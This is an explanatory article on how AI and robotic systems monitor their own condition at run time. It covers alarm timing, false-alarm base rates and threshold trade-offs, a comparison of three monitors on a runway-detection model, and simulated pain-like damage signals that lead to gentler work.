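# How AI systems monitor their own condition at run time, and what makes their alarms useful

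## What self-monitoring is and when an alarm is useful

Self-monitoring in an AI system means that part of the system, or a component attached to it, checks the system's inputs, internal state, outputs or hardware while it runs. That part or component is the self-monitor. It reads measured quantities, called signals, such as an uncertainty score, a motor's temperature or the age of the latest camera image, and raises an alarm when a signal shows that a response is needed. The response may be to slow down, switch to a backup, stop or call a person. Computers had simple self-monitors long before machine learning became common. For example, a watchdog timer restarts a computer whose software has stopped responding.

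*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes monitoring as an extension of testing. Learned models especially need it because developers cannot test them on every situation they will meet, and even a subtle change in their data or surroundings can make them worse after release. A test includes the right answer, but the review notes that the right answer is often missing at run time, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error, such as a shift in the inputs. Much of the difficulty with alarms arises because these signs only hint at whether the output is wrong.

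### Fault, error, failure and harm

A hypothetical robot drives through an orchard spraying pesticide, using a camera to find its way. It has a rule to shut the spray valve whenever a person comes within three metres of the nozzle. A bug in the software that reads the camera makes it deliver the same image of an empty row over and over. When a worker steps into the row, the valve stays open and the spray hits her.

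*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the source of the usual vocabulary for such a chain. A *fault* is the established or presumed cause of an error. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *failure* is the event at which the system's service departs from correct service. In the orchard, the fault is the bug, which lay dormant for months until the heat activated it. The error is the stale picture in the robot's memory. The failure occurs when the worker is inside three metres and the valve is still open. *Harm* is the injury to the worker, which is outside the robot.

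Each step in this chain can happen without leading to the next. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system. If the camera software recovers before anyone enters the row, the robot has had an error but no failure. If the robot does fail, the worker may still see it coming and step back, so the failure causes no harm. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the car industry's standard for the safety of electronics, usually cited as ISO 26262, likewise treats a failure as a hazard only where the surroundings let it contribute to an accident. For example, a car that jerks is only a nuisance in most places, but it is dangerous if it has just started to cross an intersection.

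The use of these terms also depends on the level of description. In the ISO scheme, a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. The frozen image is a failure of the orchard camera but a fault in the robot, and it may not cause the robot itself to fail. From here on, the terms apply to the whole system unless the text names another level.

A self-monitor can catch either an error or the failure it leads to. Catching the error leaves more time to respond, but some errors would have gone away without causing a failure, and an alarm about them will look unnecessary afterwards.

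### What a system can sense about itself

The most familiar signals are about hardware health. Sensors drift, saturate, drop out or get knocked out of alignment; motors overheat and brakes wear. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey on robots and other machines that act physically, singles out gradual faults as particularly difficult, because a slowly drifting sensor keeps producing plausible readings while the safety margin shrinks.

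Freshness is separate from health, since a working sensor can deliver its data too late. *Maxwait* (2026), a paper on timing in distributed systems, describes an emergency-braking component that waits at most 50 milliseconds when it expects two sensor inputs. The component needs its own timer, because a check that runs when a late message arrives will never run if the message does not arrive. The timer works even when the whole network is down, provided the local computer is still running. A freshness check can still miss old data. If the buggy software in the orchard puts a new time stamp on the old image, the image will pass as fresh, and only a comparison with another source will expose the problem, for example by showing that the wheels are turning while the picture does not move.

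A monitor can also measure how familiar an input is. Naveed and colleagues distinguish *data drift*, in which the inputs as a whole move away from the training data, from *out-of-distribution* inputs, a broad class that includes novel objects, corrupted images and deliberate attacks. Measuring familiarity does not detect *concept drift*, in which the inputs look the same but the correct answers change.

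A model's uncertainty is related to how familiar an input is, but the model may still assign high confidence to something unlike anything in its training data. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that uncertainty is useful only when it changes a decision, for example by making a robot look again or move more slowly.

Finally, a system can monitor its progress on the task. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, notes that a robot which grasps the wrong cup may trigger no system-health alarm, since every motor and sensor is working. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that treats this kind of failure as a separate problem. Sentinel detects erratic behaviour from statistical changes in the robot's actions over time, and it uses a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to judge whether the robot is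 consistently doing something that will not solve the task. A single replan, slow task or human intervention may be harmless, but a growing number of them can indicate that margins are shrinking.

### Four requirements for a useful alarm

Having signals is the easy part. Whether an alarm does any good depends on four further things.

- **Timeliness.** The alarm must come while a response can still prevent the harm. Otherwise it only documents the accident.
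- **Distribution.** Signals must come from enough parts of the system, or a fault in an unwatched part will raise no alarm at all.
- **Structured signals.** The signal must identify what is wrong, where, since when and how severely. Without that, the system may choose a response that does nothing or makes matters worse.
- **Validation.** Someone must have tested the threshold, and where time allows something must check the individual alarm. This guards against acting on noise, and against trusting a monitor that misses most failures.

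*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving simulation in which researchers injected faults into the commands that steer a car through its mission, such as a fault that makes it reach a required checkpoint late or skip it. One of the monitors, which looked ahead for dangers to the vehicle itself, detected none of the mission faults. The share of successful missions was 48% with this monitor and 44% with no monitor, a difference well within the margin of error of 9 percentage points. The monitor was working, but none of its signals related to checkpoints, and a car can miss a checkpoint while driving safely.

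Adding sensors does not always improve coverage, because they can fail together. In an example from the vocabulary part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a system compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If both sensors go wrong in the same way, the difference stays small and the system raises no alarm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists things that supposedly separate sensors may share, including clocks, power supplies, calibration and training data.

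Distribution also has drawbacks. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), a study of how carmakers arrange a vehicle's electronics, spreading a function over many components increases the delay before the car reaches a safe state. Putting everything on one central computer reduces the delay but creates a single point of failure. If any one of several detectors can raise the alarm, their false alarms may also add up, a risk that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* acknowledges for Sentinel.

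The argument for structured signals is that no single response is safe in every situation. Stopping at once may suit a robot arm bolted to a bench, but it can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. In the orchard, an alarm that indicates only that something is wrong isn't enough to determine whether to shut the valve, halt the wheels or change cameras. If the signal also shows that the front camera has been frozen for 0.3 seconds and that there is no second view of the row, the right response is to shut the valve.

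### The time budget

Timeliness comes down to a sum:

detection delay + confirmation time + reaction time ≤ time from fault to harm

The detection delay runs from the start of the fault to the alarm. For a dormant fault, it makes sense to measure from when the fault becomes active. Confirmation covers any further check before the system acts, and reaction lasts until the response takes effect.

Suppose the spray would hit the worker 2.0 seconds after the image freezes. The monitor raises an alarm after 0.3 seconds, then spends 0.5 seconds comparing the picture with the wheel sensors, and the valve takes 0.9 seconds to close. The spray therefore stops after 1.7 seconds, 0.3 seconds before it would hit the worker. If an engineer added a second 0.5-second check as a precaution, the total would rise to 2.2 seconds and the spray would hit the worker, even though the monitor had detected the fault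 and both checks had confirmed it.

The valve takes 0.9 seconds to close, so it must start closing within 1.1 seconds of the freeze to be useful. This limit is the response deadline, and it is a property of the response rather than the fault. A faster valve would make the deadline later, while a response that depends on a person reaching for a switch would make it much earlier, perhaps even before the fault.

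The right-hand side of the sum roughly matches what ISO 26262 calls the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a hazardous event. The time a system takes to detect a fault and react to it is the *fault handling time interval*, which must be shorter than the fault-tolerant interval. Confirmation has no separate term in this scheme because the detection interval, as *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* describes it, already includes "qualification" of the fault. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) presents the same scheme as four time stamps: when the fault occurs, when the system detects it, when the reaction ends and when the fault-tolerant interval ends. For the orchard robot, these fall at 0, 0.8, 1.7 and 2.0 seconds, counting confirmation as part of detection.

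The match is imperfect because the ISO interval ends at the hazardous event, which can come before anyone is hurt. If the worker crosses the three-metre line at 1.5 seconds, an engineer might set the limit there, and then a reaction that finishes at 1.7 seconds is too slow even with a single confirmation. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, by Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), reports that current practice decides where the interval ends by subjective judgement. A time budget given to a tenth of a second can therefore be less certain than it looks. The paper proposes calculating a hazard score from 0 to 100 using distance, relative speed, visibility and similar factors, and treating the hazardous event as beginning when the score passes a set value. An earlier paper, *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019),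 criticises the standard for requiring engineers to divide up the interval while giving very little guidance on how to do it.

The left-hand side is easy to underestimate. Many checks run periodically, so a fault that appears just after one check isn't detected until the next. Texas Instruments (2023), in a safety manual for a family of automotive microcontrollers, therefore ties the frequency of the checks to the fault-tolerant interval, and notes that the general industrial standard IEC 61508 has a similar quantity, the "process safety time". Average response times can also mislead, because a monitor that usually responds in 0.3 seconds but occasionally takes a full second will miss the deadline on those occasions.

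A monitor can gain time by predicting faults. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) contrasts retrospective monitors, which detect a violation only from measurements already taken, with predictive ones, which also forecast where the system is heading. In the driving simulation, a monitor that checked the current state of the mission detected 41% of the faults, yet missions succeeded no more often than with no monitor, most likely because the mission could no longer be saved by the time the current state looked wrong. The framework's own monitor looks ahead and rejects commands that would leave no way to complete the mission safely, and it did improve mission success. However, the quality of a forecast depends on the model used to make it, and a learned model of how the world moves can be wrong.

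All this suggests that a monitor needs a written specification. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks for five things for each monitored condition, here with the orchard's values filled in:

- the assumption or constraint under watch: the camera image is current;
- the signal and how often the monitor updates it: the age of the image, every 0.1 seconds;
- the threshold or rule that marks the assumption as broken: an age above 0.2 seconds, which with the checking interval gives a detection delay of at most 0.3;
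- the response and its deadline: close the valve, beginning no later than 1.1 seconds after the freeze;
- the authority that confirms or resolves the event: the wheel comparison confirms the alarm, and the farm's operator decides when spraying resumes.

The survey also recommends that designers specify what happens when the monitor itself fails, for instance because its information is stale or its service goes down.

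### Two meanings of validation

Engineers use the word "validation" for two activities. *Threshold validation* means showing, before the system relies on the monitor, that a threshold keeps its promised error rates on data not used to build the monitor. Some statistical methods can guarantee those rates under stated assumptions. *Alarm confirmation* means having a second signal or a person check an individual alarm at run time, before the system acts on it.

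Validating a threshold and adding a second sensor do not substitute for each other. Even a well-measured false-alarm rate of 5% doesn't show whether a particular alarm is false. A second sensor can help with that, but it will not catch failures for which the first signal never crossed the threshold. It also uses part of the time budget, which threshold validation does not.

Validating a threshold requires knowing which alarms were false. *Physical AI* warns that an alarm is not false merely because an intervention prevented the failure. Suppose the orchard robot shuts its valve and the worker stays dry. The log shows an alarm and no accident, just as it would after a false alarm. A team that counts such cases as false alarms will raise the threshold because the monitor worked. *Physical AI* therefore calls for independent labels of failures or their precursors. For the orchard robot, the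 team could check the camera record to see whether the image had frozen.

A person who confirms an alarm needs to be able to act on it as well as be present. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. The person also needs time. Half a second is too short for an operator to look at a screen, weigh the evidence and press a button, so the orchard robot's confirmation comes from its wheels and the operator decides afterwards.

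### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

Suppose a system performs 10,000 tasks and fails 1% of them. Its monitor detects 90% of the failures and raises false alarms on 5% of the healthy tasks. It therefore catches 90 of the 100 failing tasks but also flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are true.

Nothing has gone wrong with the monitor here. Healthy tasks outnumber failing ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them swamps the real failures. In general, if *p* is the share of tasks that fail, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

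*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For even half of the alarms to be true at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. Roughly six in seven of the original 585 alarms are false, which is one way operators can end up with alarm overload.

The unit of a false-alarm rate matters as much as the percentage. At a rate of 0.1% per step, a healthy 200-step task has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the steps are independent, which is rarely exactly true.

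Confirming each alarm with a second check can raise the share of alarms that are true. If the second check is independent of the first and has the same error rates, then of the 585 alarms it passes 81 of the true ones and about 25 of the false ones. The share of true alarms rises from 15% to 77%, but the number of missed failures also rises, from 10 to 19, and each confirmation takes time that the budget may not allow. The gain also depends heavily on the checks being independent, and two checks that share a camera will tend to make the same mistakes.

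### Moving the threshold

The other way to get fewer false alarms is to raise the threshold, so that only more extreme values of the signal trigger an alarm. This also means missing more failures. The rows below show how a monitor might perform on the same 10,000 tasks at three thresholds. All the figures are invented, and the middle row is the case above.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
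|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 20% | 2 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 40 | about 50 | 55% |

The best row depends on how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. If a missed failure is as bad as 10 false alarms, the high threshold does the least total harm. At 100 false alarms the middle threshold is best, and at 500 the low one is. Many false alarms are acceptable for an orchard robot if each one leaves a few trees unsprayed and the alternative is spraying a person. Fewer would be acceptable if each one stopped a vehicle in fast traffic, because stopping there is itself dangerous.

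Only a better signal improves both error rates at once. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures signal quality as the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen failing case above a randomly chosen healthy one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Because it covers all thresholds, an engineer cannot tell from it which threshold to use, how many alarms will be true when failures are rare, or whether the alarms will come in time.

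Some robotics researchers have started to include detection time in their scores. *ReAP* (2026), a paper on predicting robot failures, reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of healthy runs without an alarm. It also reports *normalized detection time*, which is how far into each failed run the first alarm came, as a fraction of the run's length, with a missed failure counted as 1. The paper's main score rewards early detection and penalises both misses and false alarms. The monitor with 90% detection and 5% false alarms has a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, even though most of its alarms are false. A monitor that flagged every failed run at its last step, and no healthy run, would have perfect balanced accuracy but a normalized detection time of 1, the same as a monitor that never raised an alarm.

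## Three kinds of monitor on a camera-guided landing system

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) attached three different monitors to a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested all three on the same images, which makes it possible to check whether combining imperfect monitors catches more failures or mainly raises more false alarms.

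### The landing task and the model

A vision-based landing system works out an aircraft's position from how the runway looks in its nose camera. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues describe one in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), motivated by a future in which airliners fly with a single pilot, who may not manage every task during the landing. In their design, an object detector draws a box around the runway, another model finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and ordinary geometry turns the corners into a position.

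Dario and colleagues monitor only the detector, YOLOv5-n, which is a small and fast member of a widely used family of object detectors. They trained it on 6,410 images of 22 runways from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset that consists mostly of synthetic views from Google Earth Studio. Their test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image.

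A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the area the two boxes cover together. The usual requirement is 50%, but the team chose a stricter one because landing needs precise positions. The model fails on an image if it misses the runway or draws a box that matches no runway. It failed on 20.2% of the test images, or about 447.

### What each monitor reads and what it misses

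The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions a system is designed to work in. For this detector, it covers landings in clear daylight, on a fully visible runway with standard markings, with the aircraft inside an approach cone. To be inside the cone, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point, on a descent path of 2.2° to 3.8° and within 4° of the centreline, and its roll, pitch and heading must also be within set limits.

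The ODD monitor compares these six numbers with their limits and rejects the image if any of them is out of range. On a real aircraft, the numbers would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors. Its alarm is a structured signal, since it can show which limit the aircraft has crossed and by how much. But the monitor does not use the image itself, so it cannot detect a dirty lens or any error the model makes while the aircraft is within the limits. It also covers only part of the ODD. The ODD excludes fog, but LARD has no weather records, so the team could check only the cone.

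The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether an image resembles the training images. It reduces each image to four numbers: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the grey levels are) and the share of pixels that lie on edges. For each number, the team fitted a curve to the values from the training images and set cut-offs at its extremes, for example at the rarest 1% of values. The monitor rejects an image if any number is beyond a cut-off.

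The four measures come from drone flights that Torens, Jünger and colleagues describe in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025). For one flight they blurred the camera's view by putting three layers of clear tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same, but the edge measure never rose above 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the other flights. A monitor without the edge measure would probably have missed the blur.

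Four numbers leave out most of what is in a picture. An image with a truck on the runway can have ordinary brightness and edges. Models also fail on familiar inputs, which even an ideal OOD monitor would accept. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector for image classifiers. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in the median test. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

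Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that a monitor should be judged by whether it catches the model's errors. They call the inputs that a model handles correctly its *scope* and the rest *out-of-model-scope*, or OMS. Dario and colleagues use "OMS monitor" for any monitor that reads the model's internal values or its outputs. Theirs reads logits, the raw scores that the network computes just before its final output. To build it, they collected the logits of every correct detection in the training images, grouped similar ones, and recorded the lowest and highest values in each group. At run time, the monitor rejects an image if a detection's logits do not fit within any group's ranges.

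This monitor misses errors whose logits resemble those of a correct detection. It also has nothing to check when the model finds no runway. Its alarms are harder to interpret than those of the other monitors, because strange logits can come from a strange image or from the model's mistake on an ordinary one.

The three monitors run in series. The ODD and OOD monitors act before the model runs, and the OMS monitor acts afterwards on whatever they let through.

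### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, devised three scores for monitors, which Dario and colleagues simplify so that they only require counting images. Suppose the model fails on a share *p* of the images. If *d* is the monitor's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, both per image, then:

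- **safety gain** = *pd*, the share of all images that fail and that the monitor rejects;
- **residual hazard** = *p*(1 − *d*), the share of all images that fail and that the monitor accepts;
- **availability cost** = (1 − *p*)*f*, the share of all images that the model handles correctly but the monitor rejects.

For example, suppose the model fails on 20 of 100 images, and the monitor rejects 15 images, including 6 of the 20 failures. The safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard 0.14 and the availability cost 0.09. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate, here 0.20.

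A positive safety gain doesn't prove that a monitor works. A monitor that rejected 15 images at random would on average reject 3 failing images and 12 correct ones, for a safety gain of 0.03. A monitor that rejected everything would have no residual hazard, so safety gain and residual hazard have to be read alongside the availability cost.

### Results on ordinary images

Dario and colleagues report the three scores in this table for the unaltered test images. The last two columns show the detection and false-alarm rates calculated from those scores.

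| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
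| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The ODD and OOD monitors rejected failing images only slightly more often than correct ones, so they did little better than random rejection. With about 447 failing images, a gap of up to four percentage points could easily be due to chance. Only the OMS monitor clearly distinguished failing images from correct ones. The team tested one setting of each monitor, so the results at other thresholds are unknown.

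Limits on flying conditions can work much better than this. On the drone flights, Torens and colleagues used a model that detects people on the ground. When they excluded images from outside the ODD, its precision (the share of its detections that were correct) rose from 0.74 to 0.96, and its recall (the share of people it found) rose from 0.51 to 0.87. Some flights went far beyond the limits, with the camera tilted by 45° when the ODD allowed 10°, so the excluded images were probably much harder than those the landing monitor rejected.

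The runway detector's precision and recall help explain why the OMS monitor caught so few failures. A recall of 0.781 means that the model missed about 484 runways, and a precision of 0.869 means that it drew only about 260 wrong boxes, so at least 224 images must have had no box. The OMS monitor caught only about 88 failing images, so it must have missed most of these empty ones. These counts are approximate because the published figures do not quite agree, with 484 missed runways but only 447 failing images. Still, roughly half of the failures seem to be of a kind that this monitor cannot detect. A simpler check could catch many of them, because something is probably wrong if the navigation sensors place the aircraft inside the cone and the model finds no runway.

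### Do the monitors complement each other?

In guidance that Torens and colleagues quote, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to monitor both the inputs and the outputs of a learned component, so a certified system would probably need more than one kind of monitor.

Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors are complementary, because the safety gain of a combination nearly matches the sum of the separate gains. For the ODD and OOD monitors, the separate gains add up to 0.087 and the combined gain is 0.074. The difference, 0.013, is the share of images that fail and that both monitors reject.

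A small overlap, which makes the combined gain nearly the sum of the separate gains, is weak evidence that each monitor deals with its own type of failure. Two monitors that each catch about a fifth of the failures will rarely catch the same one, even if they reject images at random. If the ODD and OOD monitors rejected failing images independently of each other, their expected combined gain would be about 0.078, slightly more than the actual gain. For all three monitors, independence would give 0.102, and the actual gain was 0.097.

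For false alarms, the availability costs of the ODD and OOD monitors add up to 0.309. If the false alarms were independent, the combined total would be about 0.279, and the actual total was 0.275. Ideally, monitors would reject different failing images but raise false alarms on the same correct ones. Here both overlaps were close to chance, so the false alarms added up almost as fast as the gains.

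Measuring what each monitor adds to the other two is more informative. Adding the OOD monitor to the ODD and OMS monitors raises the safety gain by 0.023 and the availability cost by 0.108, which means losing 4.7 correct images for each extra failure caught. The images that the ODD and OMS monitors accept already contain 4.7 correct images for each failing one, so rejecting some of them at random would do just as well. Adding the OMS monitor to the other two raises the safety gain by the same amount but the availability cost by only 0.036, or 1.6 correct images per failure. This is good evidence that the OMS monitor adds information on these images, while the OOD monitor appears to add none.

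With all three monitors, the system rejects 41% of the images, and the model fails on about 18% of the rest, down from 20% originally. Residual hazard falls mostly because the system uses fewer images, rather than because it chooses better ones. Dario and colleagues judge the availability too low for a safety-critical system.

### Results on corrupted images

In another experiment, the team altered the test images in five ways: brightness changes, defocus blur, a blur like frosted glass, fog and random pixel noise. They applied each at three strengths. The alterations did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the ODD monitor could not respond to them, and the team tested only the other two monitors.

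The OOD monitor responded strongly to most of the changes, rejecting more than 98% of the images in 7 of the 15 conditions. Under the strongest noise, the model failed on 81.6% of the images and the OOD monitor rejected every one, which reduced the residual hazard to zero. This left no failures for the OMS monitor, which comes later in the series, to detect.

The OMS monitor also performed badly under noise when used alone. At the strongest noise level, its safety gain was 0.047, which left a residual hazard of 0.769. It rejected only 6% of the failing images but 46% of the correct ones. Dario and colleagues point out that this monitor depends on the model's internal workings, so whatever disturbs the model can also disturb the monitor. Another likely reason is that heavy noise makes the model miss the runway entirely, which leaves no detection to check.

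The OMS monitor was more useful where the OOD monitor accepted most images. Under medium frosted blur, the safety gain was 0.060 for the OOD monitor, 0.062 for the OMS monitor, and 0.112 for the two together. The availability costs were 0.134, 0.108, and 0.214 respectively, so the safety gains and the false alarms were both nearly additive. The model failed on 38.6% of these images, and the two monitors together still missed most of those failures.

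The team considers a high rejection rate acceptable on corrupted images because such images are rare in practice. This is reasonable for fog, which is outside the system's operational design domain. It is less convincing for the mildest change in brightness, where the model was still right on 72% of the images and the out-of-distribution monitor rejected four fifths of those correct cases. A monitor that rejects almost all unfamiliar images will catch the model's failures on them, but it doesn't show which ones the model can handle.

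### Limits of the data and of image-by-image scoring

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes several weaknesses of the original LARD dataset, which the monitoring experiment used. Some of its landing approaches are unrealistic, and its synthetic images all come from one source. It covers only single-runway airports, although airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. LARD includes some real landing footage, but Dario and colleagues left it out because they had trained the model only on synthetic images, so their results may not carry over to a real camera.

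Other monitors for the same task may be better, but the evidence is hard to compare. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts an integrity check from satellite navigation to reject faulty model outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks for runway-related features inside the model. It reached an AUROC of 0.96, but they created the failing cases by cropping the runway out of images. The result shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is in the picture, which is much easier than detecting whether the model has located it correctly.

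Counting images also treats all errors as equal, so a box that is slightly off and a box on the wrong piece of ground each count as one failing image. Valentin and colleagues note that an error of more than two pixels in a runway corner can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes the alternative of running the same scenario with and without the monitor and comparing what happens to the whole system.

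The scores also do not account for time. Dario and colleagues score each image separately, but an aircraft on approach produces a stream of images, and one bad image may do no harm if the next is good. Their results therefore do not give detection delay or show whether false alarms would come one at a time or in long runs.

Guerin and colleagues measured how much the choice of scoring can matter by running 53 driving-simulator scenarios in which a pedestrian stepped out in front of a car, most of them with corrupted camera images. Judged image by image, the car's monitor had a safety gain of 0.187 and an availability cost of 0.065. When they counted accidents and lost driving time instead, the safety gain fell to 0.075 and the availability cost rose to 0.800. The monitor had prevented half of the accidents but removed 80% of the driving time. Part of the rise in availability cost comes from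 a simulation rule that ended a run at the first emergency stop, so one early false alarm eliminated all the driving that would have followed.

False alarms can also reduce safety. In another test, Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that has to choose an emergency landing spot. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when they scored each candidate spot separately, but only 0.108 when they scored the spot where the drone would land. If the monitor wrongly rejects a safe spot, the remaining options may be worse, and if it rejects every spot, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is.

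## Damage signals modelled on pain in simulated workers and robots

The landing monitors check each image separately and keep no record of earlier alarms. But hardware wears out over years, and a machine that doesn't store its warnings may go straight back to the work that caused them. To address this, some engineers have borrowed from biology the idea of *nociception*, the detection of stimuli that could damage the body, which triggers protective reactions such as pulling a hand away from a stove. Nociception is distinct from the subjective experience of pain, and the artificial versions copy only the detection and the reaction.

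Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, built a withdrawal reflex on a real industrial robot arm covered with ten pressure pads. Software converts the rise in pressure on a pad into a "pain gain" between 0 and 1, which stays at 0 below 6 hectopascals and reaches 0.35 at 12 and 1 at 20. When the rise exceeds 6 hectopascals, the arm pulls away, then returns to its earlier position and resumes the task. The team chose these thresholds by trial on one robot. Their 15-person study measured how people rated the movements, so it provides no evidence that the reflex prevents damage. The cycle also has no memory of the contact, so the arm can hit the obstacle again if it is still there.

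Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, studies what a memory would add. All of his results come from simulations.

### Why a body cannot safely measure its own wear

Two robots of the same model can wear at different rates under the same work. In Maass's model, the wear from each period's work is divided by the body's wear resistance, κ, which differs between bodies and which the robot cannot observe. If *W* is the total amount of wearing work that two robots have done, the difference in their remaining condition is roughly

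*W* × (1/κ₂ − 1/κ₁)

If two robots have resistances of 1.25 and 1, their conditions differ by only 0.2 percentage points when the weaker one has lost 1%, and a noisy sensor will not detect that. When the weaker robot has lost half its condition, the difference is 10 points, but by then it has used up much of what knowing its resistance would have helped it protect. Trial and error doesn't help either, because each trial wears down the robot's only body.

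How serious this is depends on the sensor. With realistic noise and individual differences in sensitivity, a statistical model using the simulated agent's observations explained at most 4% of the variation in wear resistance. When Maass removed both, the damage signal alone explained 63% to 75%. A robot with precise, well-calibrated sensors might therefore be able to estimate its own wear rate.

### How the signal leads to gentler work

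Maass's main simulation models floor layers, whose knees wear out from kneeling. Each simulated worker divides the working day among eight kinds of work, which differ in how much they produce and how much they load the knee.

The damage signal gives a separate reading for each kind of work, equal to the load that the work puts on the knee multiplied by a factor that rises as the knee deteriorates. Each reading exists only while the worker does that work, so it shows which work caused it. A high reading for kneeling means that the worker should kneel less. A structured signal like this is useful only if it identifies the cause correctly. The Cruise robotaxi of 2023, for example, detected a collision but misclassified it.

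A memory then stores the latest reading for each kind of work. Maass calls the stored number a "felt cost", but it is only a number and his model includes nothing like an emotion. Once a year, the worker chooses a new mix by solving a small optimisation problem:

maximise Σ *aⱼyⱼ* subject to Σ *aⱼcⱼ* ≤ τ

Here *aⱼ* is the share of the day spent on work *j*, *yⱼ* is its expected yield, *cⱼ* is its stored cost and τ is the ceiling on total cost. The worker produces as much as possible without exceeding the ceiling, but loses the job if the mix of work yields less than half of a healthy worker's output.

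Maass set the ceiling at 0.38 by multiplying the cost of the usual mix of work on a fresh knee by the ratio of two stresses from the medical literature. Cartilage damage begins at the first, 4.4 megapascals, and the second, 3.0 megapascals, is the normal peak in a healthy knee. He notes that the 4.4 figure comes from a model, so the ceiling is less firmly grounded than it may look.

One weakness of the rule is that it treats any work without a stored reading as harmless. Suppose for simplicity that a worker does one kind of work per year. Laying floors yields 100 and has a true harm of 0.50, carpet yields 90 with a harm of 0.42, and screed (the layer of mortar under a floor) yields 75 with a harm of 0.30. The yields are Maass's, but the harm values are invented to follow the order of his knee loads.

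| Year | Lasting memory | Only the latest reading kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floors (0.50) | Floors (0.50) |
| 2 | Carpet (0.42) | Carpet (0.42) |
| 3 | Screed (0.30) | Floors (0.50) |
| 4 | Screed (0.30) | Carpet (0.42) |

Both workers start with floors, exceed the ceiling, and switch to carpet, the best-paid job without a reading. Carpet also exceeds the ceiling. The worker with a lasting memory now has high readings for both jobs and moves on to screed, which is below the ceiling. The other worker has lost its reading for floors, so it treats them as harmless again and returns to them because they pay best. It will alternate between floors and carpet, the two most harmful jobs, until the knee gives out.

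A worker who does not keep even the latest reading never leaves floors, because each reading arrives after that year's choice and is gone by the next. The ceiling therefore never has any effect.

### Results for 2,000 simulated knees

Maass ran each of 2,000 simulated knees through the same career, from age 16 to at most 65, under several strategies. The table gives the averages, with output in the model's own units.

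| Strategy | Age when the trade ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, no signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Signal, only the latest reading kept | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Signal and lasting memory | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Gentler work from the first day, no signal | 61.5 | 34.4 |

With the signal and a lasting memory, 69.3% of the simulated workers had longer careers than they did at full effort, and the rest reached 65 either way. The average gain was 4.4 years across all workers, or 6.3 years among those whose careers would otherwise have ended early. However, 23.1% of the workers produced less over their careers than they did at full effort.

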